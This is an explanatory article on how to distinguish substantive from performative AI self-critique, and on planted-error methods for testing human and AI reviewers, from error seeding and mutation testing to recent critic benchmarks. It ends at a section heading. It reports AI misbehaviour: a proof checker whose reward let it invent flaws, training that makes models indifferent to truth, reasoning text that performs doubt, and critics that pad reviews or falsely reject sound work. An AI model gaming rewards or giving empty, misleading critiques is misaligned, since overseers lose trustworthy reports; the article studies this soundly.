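# Telling Substantive from Performative Self-Critique in AI Outputs

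## What separates a substantive criticism from a performative one

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text should come next. It learns to do this from very large collections of writing. A prompt is the instructions and material a user gives the model. With a suitable prompt, a model will criticise nearly anything, including an essay, a proof, a computer program, or an answer it just gave. Criticism of its own output is called self-critique.

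A substantive criticism identifies a real flaw in the work, explains why it is a flaw, and conveys its importance accurately. A performative criticism looks like fault-finding but would read much the same whether or not the flaw was there. Readers find the two hard to tell apart because both can use the same confident, orderly prose.

### A study of a tutoring app

A school tries out a tutoring app for one term with sixty pupils, while another sixty go without it. All of them take a maths test before and after. The pupils with the app gain 8 points on average, and the others gain 3. The study concludes that the app raises test scores. According to its description of the method, the pupils with the app also had two extra hours of teaching a week.

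The extra teaching could explain the whole difference, because two things changed at once and the scores don't show which one mattered. Methodologists call this a confounded comparison, and it is an ordinary mistake. In *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues planted flaws in 1,858 machine-learning experiments, and 20.5% of the flaws were of this type.

Three reviewers read the study. One writes what can be called the direct review:

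> The pupils who used the app also had two more hours of teaching a week than the other pupils. Extra teaching can raise scores by itself, so we can't attribute the 5-point difference to the app. The study needs a comparison group with the same teaching hours. I recommend rejecting the paper.

Another writes the generic review:

> The sample is small, and the study covers only one school over one short term. The discussion of earlier work could be fuller. Schools need more research before they adopt the app. I recommend accepting the paper with minor revisions.

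And another writes the buried review:

> 1. The title is too long. 2. The abstract omits the pupils' ages. 3. The authors give no scores from before the trial. 4. The chart needs larger labels. 5. Readers would like to know the app's price. 6. The introduction omits recent work on tablets in class. 7. The app group also had extra teaching, which the authors could discuss. 8. Two references lack page numbers. 9. The discussion repeats the results. 10. A longer follow-up would be welcome. I recommend acceptance.

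### Four tests

Every remark in the generic review is true, and its writer could defend each of them. Truth is therefore too low a bar. Four questions separate the reviews better:

1. Does the comment name the real flaw?
2. Would the comment disappear if someone removed the flaw?
3. Does the review rank the comment by its importance?
4. Does the comment change the verdict, or the revision of the work?

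| | Names the flaw | Disappears with the flaw | Ranked by importance | Changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct review | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Generic review | no | no | nothing to rank | no |
| Buried review | yes | yes | no | no |

A substantive criticism names a specific flaw, not just its general subject. "The authors should consider confounding factors" is on the right subject, but it fits almost any study that compares two groups and doesn't tell the authors what to look for. Criticisms also have to be judged one at a time, because a whole review can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They first judged whether the problem existed in the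 paper. If it did, they judged whether it mattered, and only if it mattered at least a little did they judge whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

The test of removal requires giving the same reviewers a repaired version of the study, in which both groups had the same teaching hours. The direct review should no longer include its main comment or reach the same verdict, while the generic review could stay exactly the same. This test can also expose a habit that the test of naming can miss. A reviewer who complains about unequal teaching in every school study would look perceptive on the flawed version, but would repeat the complaint on the repaired version, where it is wrong.

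Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, ran a test of this kind on 133 accepted papers about AI and language technology. They made some versions with broken logic, for example by rewording a finding so that the results no longer supported it, and others with harmless changes, such as British spelling for American. The harmless versions were needed because automatic reviews change somewhat with any change to the input. They then compared how many comments in each review dealt with the paper's logic, how positive its statements were, and what overall score it gave. The broken logic did not have a significantly larger effect than the harmless edits for any of the review systems. An artificial reviewer that always reported the flaw did produce a significant difference, so the method could have detected one. The systems ran on models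 such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the result describes automatic reviewers of that period.

The buried review fails at ranking. Its seventh comment is the only one that matters, and an author working down the list would reach it after correcting the title and the chart labels. Researchers can quantify how much each flaw matters by giving it a severity score, but people who receive AI reviews notice the problem without scores. The AAAI conference, a large annual meeting of AI researchers, gave all 22,977 papers in its main review for 2026 an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which authors and committee members found the AI reviews better than the human ones at identifying technical errors, but also more likely to overemphasise minor issues.

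A criticism can fail the test of consequences and still be substantive. In the same survey, only 13.8% of the responding committee members agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed, but a paper may have no flaw big enough to change its outcome, or the human reviewers may have already seen the flaw. The test is fair when the flaw is decisive, meaning that it defeats the work's main claim by itself, as the extra teaching does. With self-critique there is often no verdict to change, so the tester compares the model's first answer with the one it gives after criticising it. In *RealCritic* (2025), self-critique changed the models' accuracy by between -5.1% and +3.3% on average, so some models' second answers were worse.

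Wording alone doesn't make a criticism performative. "The sample is small" would be the decisive criticism of a study with six pupils. A tester has to know the work and what is wrong with it before they can answer any of the four questions.

### Causes other than deceit

The tests concern what a text does and don't establish why the model wrote it. A critique can be performative even if the model didn't intend to mislead anyone.

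Sometimes a model cannot find the flaw in its own output. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, describes the circularity in self-critique: a critic that shares the writer's blind spots will miss the same errors, and self-critique cannot supply missing knowledge. The model still has to write something, and it can always fall back on generic caveats.

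Habit can also produce performative criticism, because a request for criticism calls for a critique whether or not there is anything to criticise. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early OpenAI paper on training models to critique, describes a model that was forced to produce a critique even of a perfect answer. The researchers used separate scores to decide whether to ask for a critique and whether to keep it. Someone who types "find the problems in this" into a chat window also forces the model to produce a critique, but without those scores.

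Training can also favour empty text. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback made models significantly more prone to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, meaning statements made without regard to whether they are true. These include empty rhetoric and weasel words, both familiar from bad reviews. The term suits generic reviews because, unlike lies, they can be written without keeping track of the truth.

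Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) use "performative" in a similar way in *Reasoning Theater*, a study of the reasoning that models write before they answer. They define it as the gap between how early they can predict a model's final answer from its internal activity and how early another model can predict it from the written reasoning. On easy recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS had often settled on an answer long before their text revealed it. But the models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses with large internal shifts. Text that looks like self-doubt sometimes reflects real uncertainty, which is a good reason to measure it before dismissing it.

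### How researchers score a critic

A critic is a model prompted or trained to write critiques. To score one, a tester needs work with known flaws, often made by planting errors. The detection rate is the share of known flaws that the review finds, and precision is the share of its comments that are correct. A false alarm is a comment that reports a flaw that isn't there, such as the third item of the buried review, since the authors did report scores from before the trial.

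The tutoring study has one known flaw. The generic review missed it but said nothing untrue, so its detection rate is 0% and its precision is 100%. The buried review found the flaw and made one false remark in ten, so its detection rate is 100% and its precision is 90%. The buried review scores well on both measures even though it recommends publishing a worthless conclusion, because neither measure accounts for how a review ranks the flaws it names or what consequences it draws from them.

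A critic can also achieve a perfect detection rate by condemning everything. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review chip-design code, found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. It advises engineering teams to measure false rejections explicitly, because they are the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable.

When there are thousands of comments, a model judge usually decides whether each one matches a known flaw. The judge is a second language model given a narrow question. The 2026 evaluation of *ProReviewer*, an automatic reviewer of research papers, used GPT-5.4 nano to check whether any of the weaknesses listed in each review identified the planted error. Judges also make mistakes. In Dycke and Gurevych's study, GPT-4o-mini matched statements across pairs of reviews, and two people who checked its work on 50 pairs found an accuracy of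 0.78. An error rate of that size can hide a small difference between two critics.

### Training by reward

Developers also use scores to train critics. The model writes many critiques, a rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to write more like the high-scoring critiques. The rule is nearly always a stand-in for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how user ratings stand in for helpful conversation and passing tests stands in for working code, and how models learn to score highly in ways nobody intended.

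A proof checker from the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how this can go wrong for criticism. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts grade mathematical proofs as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors) or 1 (complete). The checker read a proof, listed its problems and predicted the grade. Provided that the output followed the required format, the reward was

reward = 1 − |predicted grade − expert grade|

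When experts have graded a proof 0, a checker that predicts 0 earns the full reward of 1 whether it finds the fatal gap or invents one, because the reward doesn't depend on the list of problems. The developers saw this and added a second check on whether the problems exist. Under the original rule, a reviewer who rejected the tutoring study for its small sample would earn as much as the writer of the direct review.

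### Why people rely on self-critique, and why good prose is weak evidence

Models check their own work most visibly in software. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude writes about 90% of the code for the programming tool Claude Code. Wang and two co-authors (2026) explain in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before anyone asks a human to look. Between June and September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, but changes also go through automated tests, security checks and human approval, so the drop can't be attributed to self-review alone.

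*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of those who answered, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote, but only 22% said their organisations track how many defects get past review.

The AAAI system reviewed all its papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. A self-critique stage checked each draft review for unsupported claims before the final version went out.

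Critiques are also used to supervise other models. People cannot easily judge a long program or a summary of a text they have not read, but they can often judge a specific criticism of it, because checking a reported bug is easier than finding one. Saunders and colleagues found that people who were shown a model's critiques identified about 50% more flaws in summaries. Some developers now use a model in place of the person. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a copy of the model compares several of the model's own lines of reasoning in pairs, and each one is rewarded for how well it does in these comparisons as well as for reaching the right answer. If the copy favors polished reasoning, this training would teach the model to produce it.

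People, too, can mistake length for substance. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested this at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. It lengthened ten real reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating summaries and copying in the abstract of the paper under review, then randomly gave 458 experienced reviewers either the short or the long version to rate. The long versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Coverage gained more than any other criterion, although the padding covered nothing new.

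Models pad their reviews without being asked to. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. GPT-5 averaged 3,447 words per review, while the human reviewers averaged 454. Llama 4 Scout averaged 1,893 words, about four times the human length, but its scores did not separate the papers the conference accepted (8.00 on average) from those it rejected (8.03).

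Specific detail is not a reliable sign of substance either. *TADDLE* (2026) classifies deficient reviews and includes a category for feedback that "appears specific but is superficial". In such feedback, the reviewer uses the paper's own vocabulary to point out limitations but gives no direction for improving the paper. A model can produce these comments for any paper, since the vocabulary is in the prompt.

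Fluent critiques can still be substantive, but the scientists whose ratings Kim and colleagues collected had to consult the papers to judge whether they were. In those ratings, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on correctness, importance and evidence combined, against 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

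## Seeded bugs and manuscripts with planted errors before language models

Programmers planted errors in computer programs decades before anyone asked a language model for a critique. They wanted to estimate how many real bugs remained after a round of checking. The number of bugs found isn't enough to tell, since thirty could be nearly all of them or only a small part. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, usually gets the credit for the method, called error seeding, which he described in a company report in 1972.

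### Mills's estimate

Before the check, someone adds S bugs to the program and keeps a list of them. The reviewers, who haven't seen the list, then find s of the planted bugs and n natural ones. The fraction s/S is their detection rate for planted bugs. If they find natural bugs at the same rate, n is that same fraction of N, the total number of natural bugs, and so

N = n × S / s

Suppose the team plants 20 bugs and the reviewers find 15 of them, along with 30 natural bugs. The reviewers caught three quarters of the planted bugs, so the 30 should be three quarters of the natural ones. That gives an estimate of 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 natural bugs, with 10 still hidden. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by releasing tagged fish and seeing what share of the tags turns up in the next catch.

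The estimate is right only if planted and natural bugs are equally easy to find. If the program has 60 natural bugs that are subtler than the planted ones, the reviewers might find only half of them. They would still report 30, the formula would still give 40, and the team would expect 10 hidden bugs when there are 30. Planted bugs that are too hard cause the opposite error. If the reviewers find only 10 of the 20, the same 30 natural bugs lead to an estimate of 60, even if the program has 40. The team can't tell from its results which case it is in, because it can measure the difficulty of only the bugs it planted.

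Chance adds more uncertainty when few bugs are planted. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted bugs, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91% (a 95% confidence interval). In the example, that range alone would put the number of natural bugs between 33 and 59.

### Mutation testing

Planting bugs by hand is slow, and the result depends on who does it. Mutation testing automates the work. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, or a deleted statement. Programmers use these copies, called mutants, to evaluate a test suite, a collection of automatic checks that run the program and compare its output with the right answer. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that fail at least one check the original passes.

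A lecture titled *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* gives the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a and b. It returns a if a < b, and otherwise returns b. The only test checks that the function returns 1 when a is 1 and b is 2.

- One mutant has > in place of <. It returns 2, so the test catches it.
- Another has lost the comparison and always returns b. The test catches this one too, but a test with the numbers in the opposite order would not, because b would then be the right answer.
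- A third has ≤ in place of <. It behaves differently only when the two numbers are equal, and then either answer is correct, so no test can ever catch it.

The third mutant changes the code without introducing a flaw, so counting it as a missed bug makes the tests look worse than they are.

Andrews (2005) tested whether mutants can stand in for real bugs by comparing the two in several programs with known faults, and found that they were similar. Hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. If that holds generally, Mills's method with hand-planted bugs would tend to overestimate how many natural bugs remain.

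Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, ran a much larger comparison. They collected 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five open-source programs, and generated 230,000 mutants. For each bug, they compared the developers' own test suite with and without one test that exposed the bug. If the suite caught more mutants with that test, they counted the bug as coupled to the mutants, which was true of 73% of the bugs.

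Some of that agreement arises because a test that runs more of the program reaches more mutants, whatever it checks. The additional test raised the mutation score in 94% of the 222 comparisons where it ran code the other tests had not reached, and in 59% of the 258 where it ran no new code.

Just and colleagues examined the 95 uncoupled bugs by hand. For 32 of them, a better tool could have made a suitable mutant, for example by swapping two inputs of the same type. For the other 63, about one in six of all the bugs, they knew of no obvious kind of small change that would produce one, so a test suite could catch every mutant and still miss bugs like these.

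They also found that test suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to catch the real bug, and that the mutation score predicted this better than the share of code the tests ran. This supports using mutants to compare test suites, but not using them in Mills's formula, which needs the two detection rates to be equal, not just correlated.

### Papers with planted errors

Scientific journals rely on peer review, in which an editor asks researchers in the paper's field whether a submitted paper deserves publication. Around the end of the 1990s, medical journals began testing reviewers with planted errors.

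Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote a fictitious paper about a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine. They planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 203 of whom returned a review.

*Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) used a real paper that the medical journal *BMJ* had accepted but not yet published. The researchers added eight weaknesses to it and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. They mainly wanted to find out whether reviewers did better if they didn't know who the authors were, or if they had to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference, and each group found an average of between 1.7 and 2.1 of the eight weaknesses. One group received the paper in the usual way, without knowing that it was part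 of a study, and didn't perform significantly differently either.

The largest of these experiments also took place at the *BMJ*. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published trials about ways of organising medical care, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. Of the 1,256 reviewers they considered, 609 agreed to take part. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, and the journal didn't pay them. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues analysed which errors the reviewers had found. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers.

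| Experiment | Planted errors | Reviews | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, 13 minor | 203 | about a third of the major errors |
| Godlee | 8 | 221 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues | 9 major, 5 minor in each of three papers | 418 to 522 per paper | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors |

These results correspond to average detection rates of 25% to about 34%, but individual reviewers varied widely. Martyn (2011), a co-author of the 1998 *BMJ* experiment, describes its results in *Peer review* through an imaginary conversation between an editor and Socrates. A few reviewers commented on four or five of the eight errors, more found one or two, and "quite a lot" found none.

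The reviewers missed serious errors as well as small ones. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, 68% didn't realise that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions. In the later *BMJ* papers, the error that reviewers found most often was biased randomisation. The researchers had not assigned treatments to participants by chance, so the groups might have differed from the start. Even so, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject a paper had found this error, compared with over 60% of those who rejected it.

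### Did the reviewers see more than they wrote down?

A reviewer who finds three fatal errors has little reason to look for a fourth. Schroter and colleagues raised this possibility themselves in 2004, and a letter to Times Higher Education offers an example. Its writer had reviewed the *BMJ*'s paper with eight errors without knowing it was a test. The review listed three fatal flaws, said there were others, and offered a fuller list if the editors wanted one. By the experiment's count, this reviewer missed most of the errors, even though the review was adequate by any sensible standard.

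Two results give this explanation some support. According to an editorial described in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, 260 readers of a clinical trial report missed 95% of its 39 discrepancies. If that is an average per reader, each found about two, as did the *BMJ*'s reviewers when there were only eight errors to find. The comparison is loose because the papers and readers were different. If reviewers usually report two or three serious problems and then stop, planting more errors will lower their detection rate without making them worse at reviewing.

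But stopping early can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers who did not reject the *BMJ* papers had not found enough to condemn them, so they had every reason to keep looking, yet they found fewer errors than the reviewers who did. In Baxt and colleagues' study, too, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, while the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%.

These results also show that a correct verdict is weak evidence of a thorough review. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right recommendation for all three test papers. On the second paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection, although they had found an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors.

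One advantage of counting planted errors over rating reviews by general impression is that people seem to agree more closely on the result. In the 2004 experiment, two researchers separately counted the major errors each review identified, and two editors separately rated its overall quality. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.91 for the error counts and 0.65 for the quality ratings.

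### Whether training helped

Martyn's editor admits to Socrates that hardly anyone gets trained to review papers. Training is an obvious remedy, and Schroter and colleagues tested it in the 2004 experiment by dividing the reviewers at random into three groups. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a full day of training, another received a package of exercises to do at home, and the control group received nothing. Both kinds of training taught reviewers how to judge randomised trials, the type of paper used in the test.

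Two to three months later, the reviewers received the second paper. Those given the home package found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors and those who had attended the training day found 2.96, against 2.13 in the control group. Trained reviewers therefore found about one more error than the control group, but still missed about six. On the third paper, roughly six months after the training, the averages for the same three groups were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71. Those differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the reviewers' earlier scores and the number of comparisons.

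Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reviewed ten randomised trials of such training. Only one, with 418 reviewers, provided evidence on error detection. Trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These figures closely match those for the *BMJ*'s third paper. Cochrane interprets them more favourably, as a slight improvement, but rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

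Training had a more lasting effect on the verdicts. Reviewers with the home package recommended rejecting the second paper in 92% of cases and the third in 91%, compared with 76% and 74% in the control group. Every paper in the experiment deserved rejection, and without a sound paper for comparison, we can't tell whether the training made reviewers more discerning or only harsher.

### What a critic's score should be compared with

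A critic that finds a third of the planted flaws in a paper has done about as well as the reviewers of two medical journals. Even the reviewers just trained for the task missed about two thirds of the major errors. A detection rate therefore means little until people have reviewed the same work and been scored by the same matching rule.

The human baseline has to come from the same work because people's detection rates depend on more than the errors. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. It used two versions of a paper that differed only in whether they reported that the treatment made a difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the version that reported no difference, and they gave the identical methods higher marks in the other version. A human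 baseline from one set of papers could therefore be too high or too low for another.

The comparison also depends on how many people review each paper, since journals often use more than one reviewer. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, three reviewers together would find about 66% of the errors (1 − 0.7³). The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. A critic that finds half the planted errors could therefore do better than a typical reviewer but worse than a panel of three.

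The *BMJ* volunteers may also have been better than average. In the 2004 experiment, reviewers who dropped out after the first paper found 2.11 major errors in it on average, while those who continued found 2.67. Schroter and colleagues counted the planted errors that reviewers reported but not their false alarms, so the results provide a human baseline for detection but not for precision.

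## How a planted flaw is made and how far it resembles a real one

The *BMJ* experiments needed only a few papers because hundreds of people reviewed each one. A test of AI critics has few critics to compare, so it needs many errors. For an early test, *ReviewerGPT* (2023), Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer science papers by hand, each with one deliberate error, and GPT-4 found 7 of the errors. With so few papers, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 81%.

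Later testers had language models write the errors. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, produced 713 flawed papers this way.

### Making a test item

Suppose a tester starts with a sound version of the tutoring study, in which both groups had the same teaching hours, and wants to give it a decisive flaw. The work has six steps:

1. Choose a claim. Here it is that the app raised test scores. An error that leaves every claim standing would be only a blemish.
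2. Design an error that undermines the claim, such as two extra hours of teaching a week for the pupils with the app.
3. Edit the paper consistently. If the method section mentions the extra hours but the abstract still says that the groups had identical timetables, a reader can find the error by comparing two sentences, without knowing anything about experiments.
4. Check that a reader can detect the error from the text alone. If the paper never mentions the extra hours, no reviewer can object to them.
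5. Check that no wording gives the error away. A sentence admitting that the extra hours "may explain the result" would do the reviewer's work.
6. Record the altered passages and an explanation of the error, so that a judge can later decide whether a review found it. Some testers also record how severe it is.

Xi and colleagues automated all six. They began with 623 papers accepted in 2025 by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers had passed peer review, they were less likely to already contain serious errors. A critic that reported one of those errors but missed the planted one would get no credit. The papers were also recent, so the models were less likely to have seen the originals in training and to spot a change from memory.

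Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 separately listed each paper's main claims and wrote one error for each. In early trials, the models often produced superficial or stylistic mistakes, so the final instructions required a conceptual error that a real author might make and ruled out any sentence that directly contradicted the one next to it.

One of the papers is about reviewers who secretly agree to review each other's work. They do this by bidding for papers, which means telling the conference which ones they would like to review. The conference scores each pairing of a reviewer and a paper, using the similarity T between the paper and the reviewer's own work, on a scale from 0 to 1. If b is 1 when the reviewer has bid for the paper and 0 otherwise, the original formula was

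score = ½ × T × 2ᵇ

so a bid doubled the score. Gemini changed it to

score = ½ × T + 0.1 × b

In one of the paper's datasets, the average similarity is 0.52. At that similarity, a bid raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52 under the original formula, but raises it only to 0.36 under the altered one. The paper still reports that colluding reviewers obtained up to 30% of the papers they wanted, which such weak bids would probably not achieve.

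Most of the errors never reached the final test:

| Errors remaining after each step | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| The model checks that the error is genuine | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| The model checks that it isn't too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Software finds the passage to replace | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| The model tries to find the error and fails | 1,560 | 632 |
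| Software turns the edited paper into a PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| One error kept for each paper | 448 | 265 |

In the fifth step, the researchers gave the altered paper to a fresh copy of the model that had written the error. They told it that a claim had been broken, but not which one or where, and discarded every error it found. They also had the model mark other passages that the error affected, such as the reported 30%, and counted those as correct answers too.

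### How the filters affect the score

Xi and colleagues then gave the papers to five models from late 2025. They asked the models to find errors rather than write a general review, because GPT-4 had done better that way in *ReviewerGPT*. Each model could return up to ten suspect passages, most serious first. GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 found 35.2%, and the other three found between 19.8% and 23.4%. When only the first passage counted, the five models found between 5% and 9% of the errors.

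A model got credit for pointing to the right passage, whether or not it identified what was wrong there. Grok 4 scored a hit on the collusion paper because the altered formula was the sixth of the seven passages it returned.

The 39.1% doesn't estimate the share of errors that GPT-5 would find in ordinary papers, because the researchers had already thrown out the errors that a model could find. Only 5% of the errors GPT-5 wrote survived all the filters. Selecting errors this way would lower any model's score.

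The scores also depend on which model planted the errors. DeepSeek found 39.3% of Gemini's errors but 28.3% of GPT-5's, and the other four models also did worse on GPT-5's. GPT-5 may write subtler errors, or its errors may be harder to find because it rejected far more of them as too easy (third row of the table). The experiment can't separate these explanations. The last filter removes any error the planting model can find, which puts that model at a disadvantage on its own errors. Xi and colleagues left each model's results on its own errors out of the ranking.

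### Deleted statements

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) describes a test small enough for one researcher to run. Working with Claude, Litvak listed 62 kinds of error in experimental psychology and planted 100 errors in 10 published papers. The first version was useless because the models caught the errors too easily. To make the test harder, Litvak deleted text as well as inserting mistakes. The deletions included a statistical transformation that one paper's method requires and the sentence in another paper explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

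Litvak ran the revised test between March and June 2026. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the improvement came from combining different models. Combining them also adds reading time, since GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on the ten papers. Litvak did not check how many of those comments were right.

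The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. A reader can check a wrong statement against the rest of the paper or general knowledge, but to notice a missing one, the reader has to know what a paper of this kind ought to contain and check that each item is there. Reading every sentence carefully doesn't help, because every remaining sentence may be true.

Language models have trouble noticing what is missing from a text even when they don't need this background knowledge. Litvak points to *AbsenceBench* (2025), in which models received both the original document and a shortened copy and did badly at identifying what had been removed. A reviewer's task is harder because only the shortened copy is available.

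A deletion is also less certain to create an error. Litvak removed two statements from one of the psychology papers, one about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data) and one about having reported every measure. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but it is a gap in the reporting rather than a demonstrable mistake. Some of the seven misses may therefore reflect weaknesses in the test as much as in the critics. The missing transformation is more clearly an error, because the analysis needs it.

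### Tests that keep the easier errors

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. A program picked out equations and paragraphs that could hold an error, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then removed changes that a reader would take for typos or that did no harm. Unlike Xi and colleagues, they didn't discard errors just because a model had found them.

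On a subset of 24 papers, the best combination was GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, a program that has the model read one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper. It found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. Better critics alone can't explain the difference between 71.6% and the 39.1% in FLAWS, because the newer test has milder filters, different papers and a different rule for what counts as a hit.

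The results by type of error are surprising:

| Type of planted error | Found by GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design or analysis | 85.2% |
| False claim | 83.3% |
| Broken reasoning | 70.0% |
| Small change in a formula or number | 47.3% |

The errors that look most superficial were the hardest to find. A flipped sign is one symbol among thousands, while a badly designed experiment may fill a paragraph. An error's depth is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a test item will be.

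Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI conference's review system in a similar way. They planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference, covering five aspects of a paper. An edit passed if the program found the passage in the source file and the paper still compiled, but these checks don't establish that the edit is an error. The system found 63.9% of the planted errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It did best on technical correctness (76.4%) and worst on significance (44.8%), meaning how the paper presents the importance of its contribution. The stage of the system that dealt with significance had found 53% of those errors, so the finished reviews left out some that the system had already found.

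### Engineering solutions and medical predictions

It can be hard to say exactly what an edit to a research paper has broken. Engineering problems are easier to control because each has a known solution. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) took 60 solutions and misstated one rule in each without changing any numbers. For example, a solution could claim that two springs side by side always carry equal forces, then correctly add their stiffnesses and reach the right final answer. The springs actually stretch by equal amounts, and the stiffer one carries more force.

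Four model judges, including GPT-5, checked each altered step and, separately, the original. An error counted as caught only if the judge objected to the altered step but not the original, the same removal test as in the tutoring example. The judges labelled at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors. Even counting a catch-all label for odd or irrelevant steps, the highest count was 33 of 60. The judges also had a correct solution to compare against, and its matching numbers may have made them less likely to object.

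Human engineers did much better on a different set of planted errors. Fifteen experts checked the benchmark's problems, with four faulty ones mixed in for each branch of engineering, and rejected the faulty ones in all 60 readings. But each of those faults was a changed number, unit or sign. The experts also knew that some items were planted, and solved an example of each problem by hand. We can't infer from their perfect score how many of the misstated rules they would have noticed.

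In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in working models that estimate a patient's risk of death or disability after a stroke. They trained eight models on data from a large trial and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or made the risk jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

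The size of these flaws is known exactly. To underestimate a group's risk, the researchers subtracted 1 from the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of a bad outcome. A patient with a 50% risk has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers the odds to about 0.37 and the estimated risk to 27%.

GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It couldn't see how a model worked, but it could enter invented patients and analyse the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and in 68 of those it listed the flaw first. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to finding 23 of 24 flaws and missing only the smallest of the reversals.

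This success has limits. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a short program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 17.3 problems per run on the models without a planted flaw, compared with 10.0 on the flawed ones. Of the reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test fixed in advance. Most of these failures described something present in the model but too small to pass, and 15% of the checkable reports described nothing that the researchers could find. Listing the planted flaw first helps someone who knows that there is one. But GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in 21 of the 24 runs without a planted flaw, and the first one listed passed the test in only 6 of them.

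### Where planted and natural errors differ

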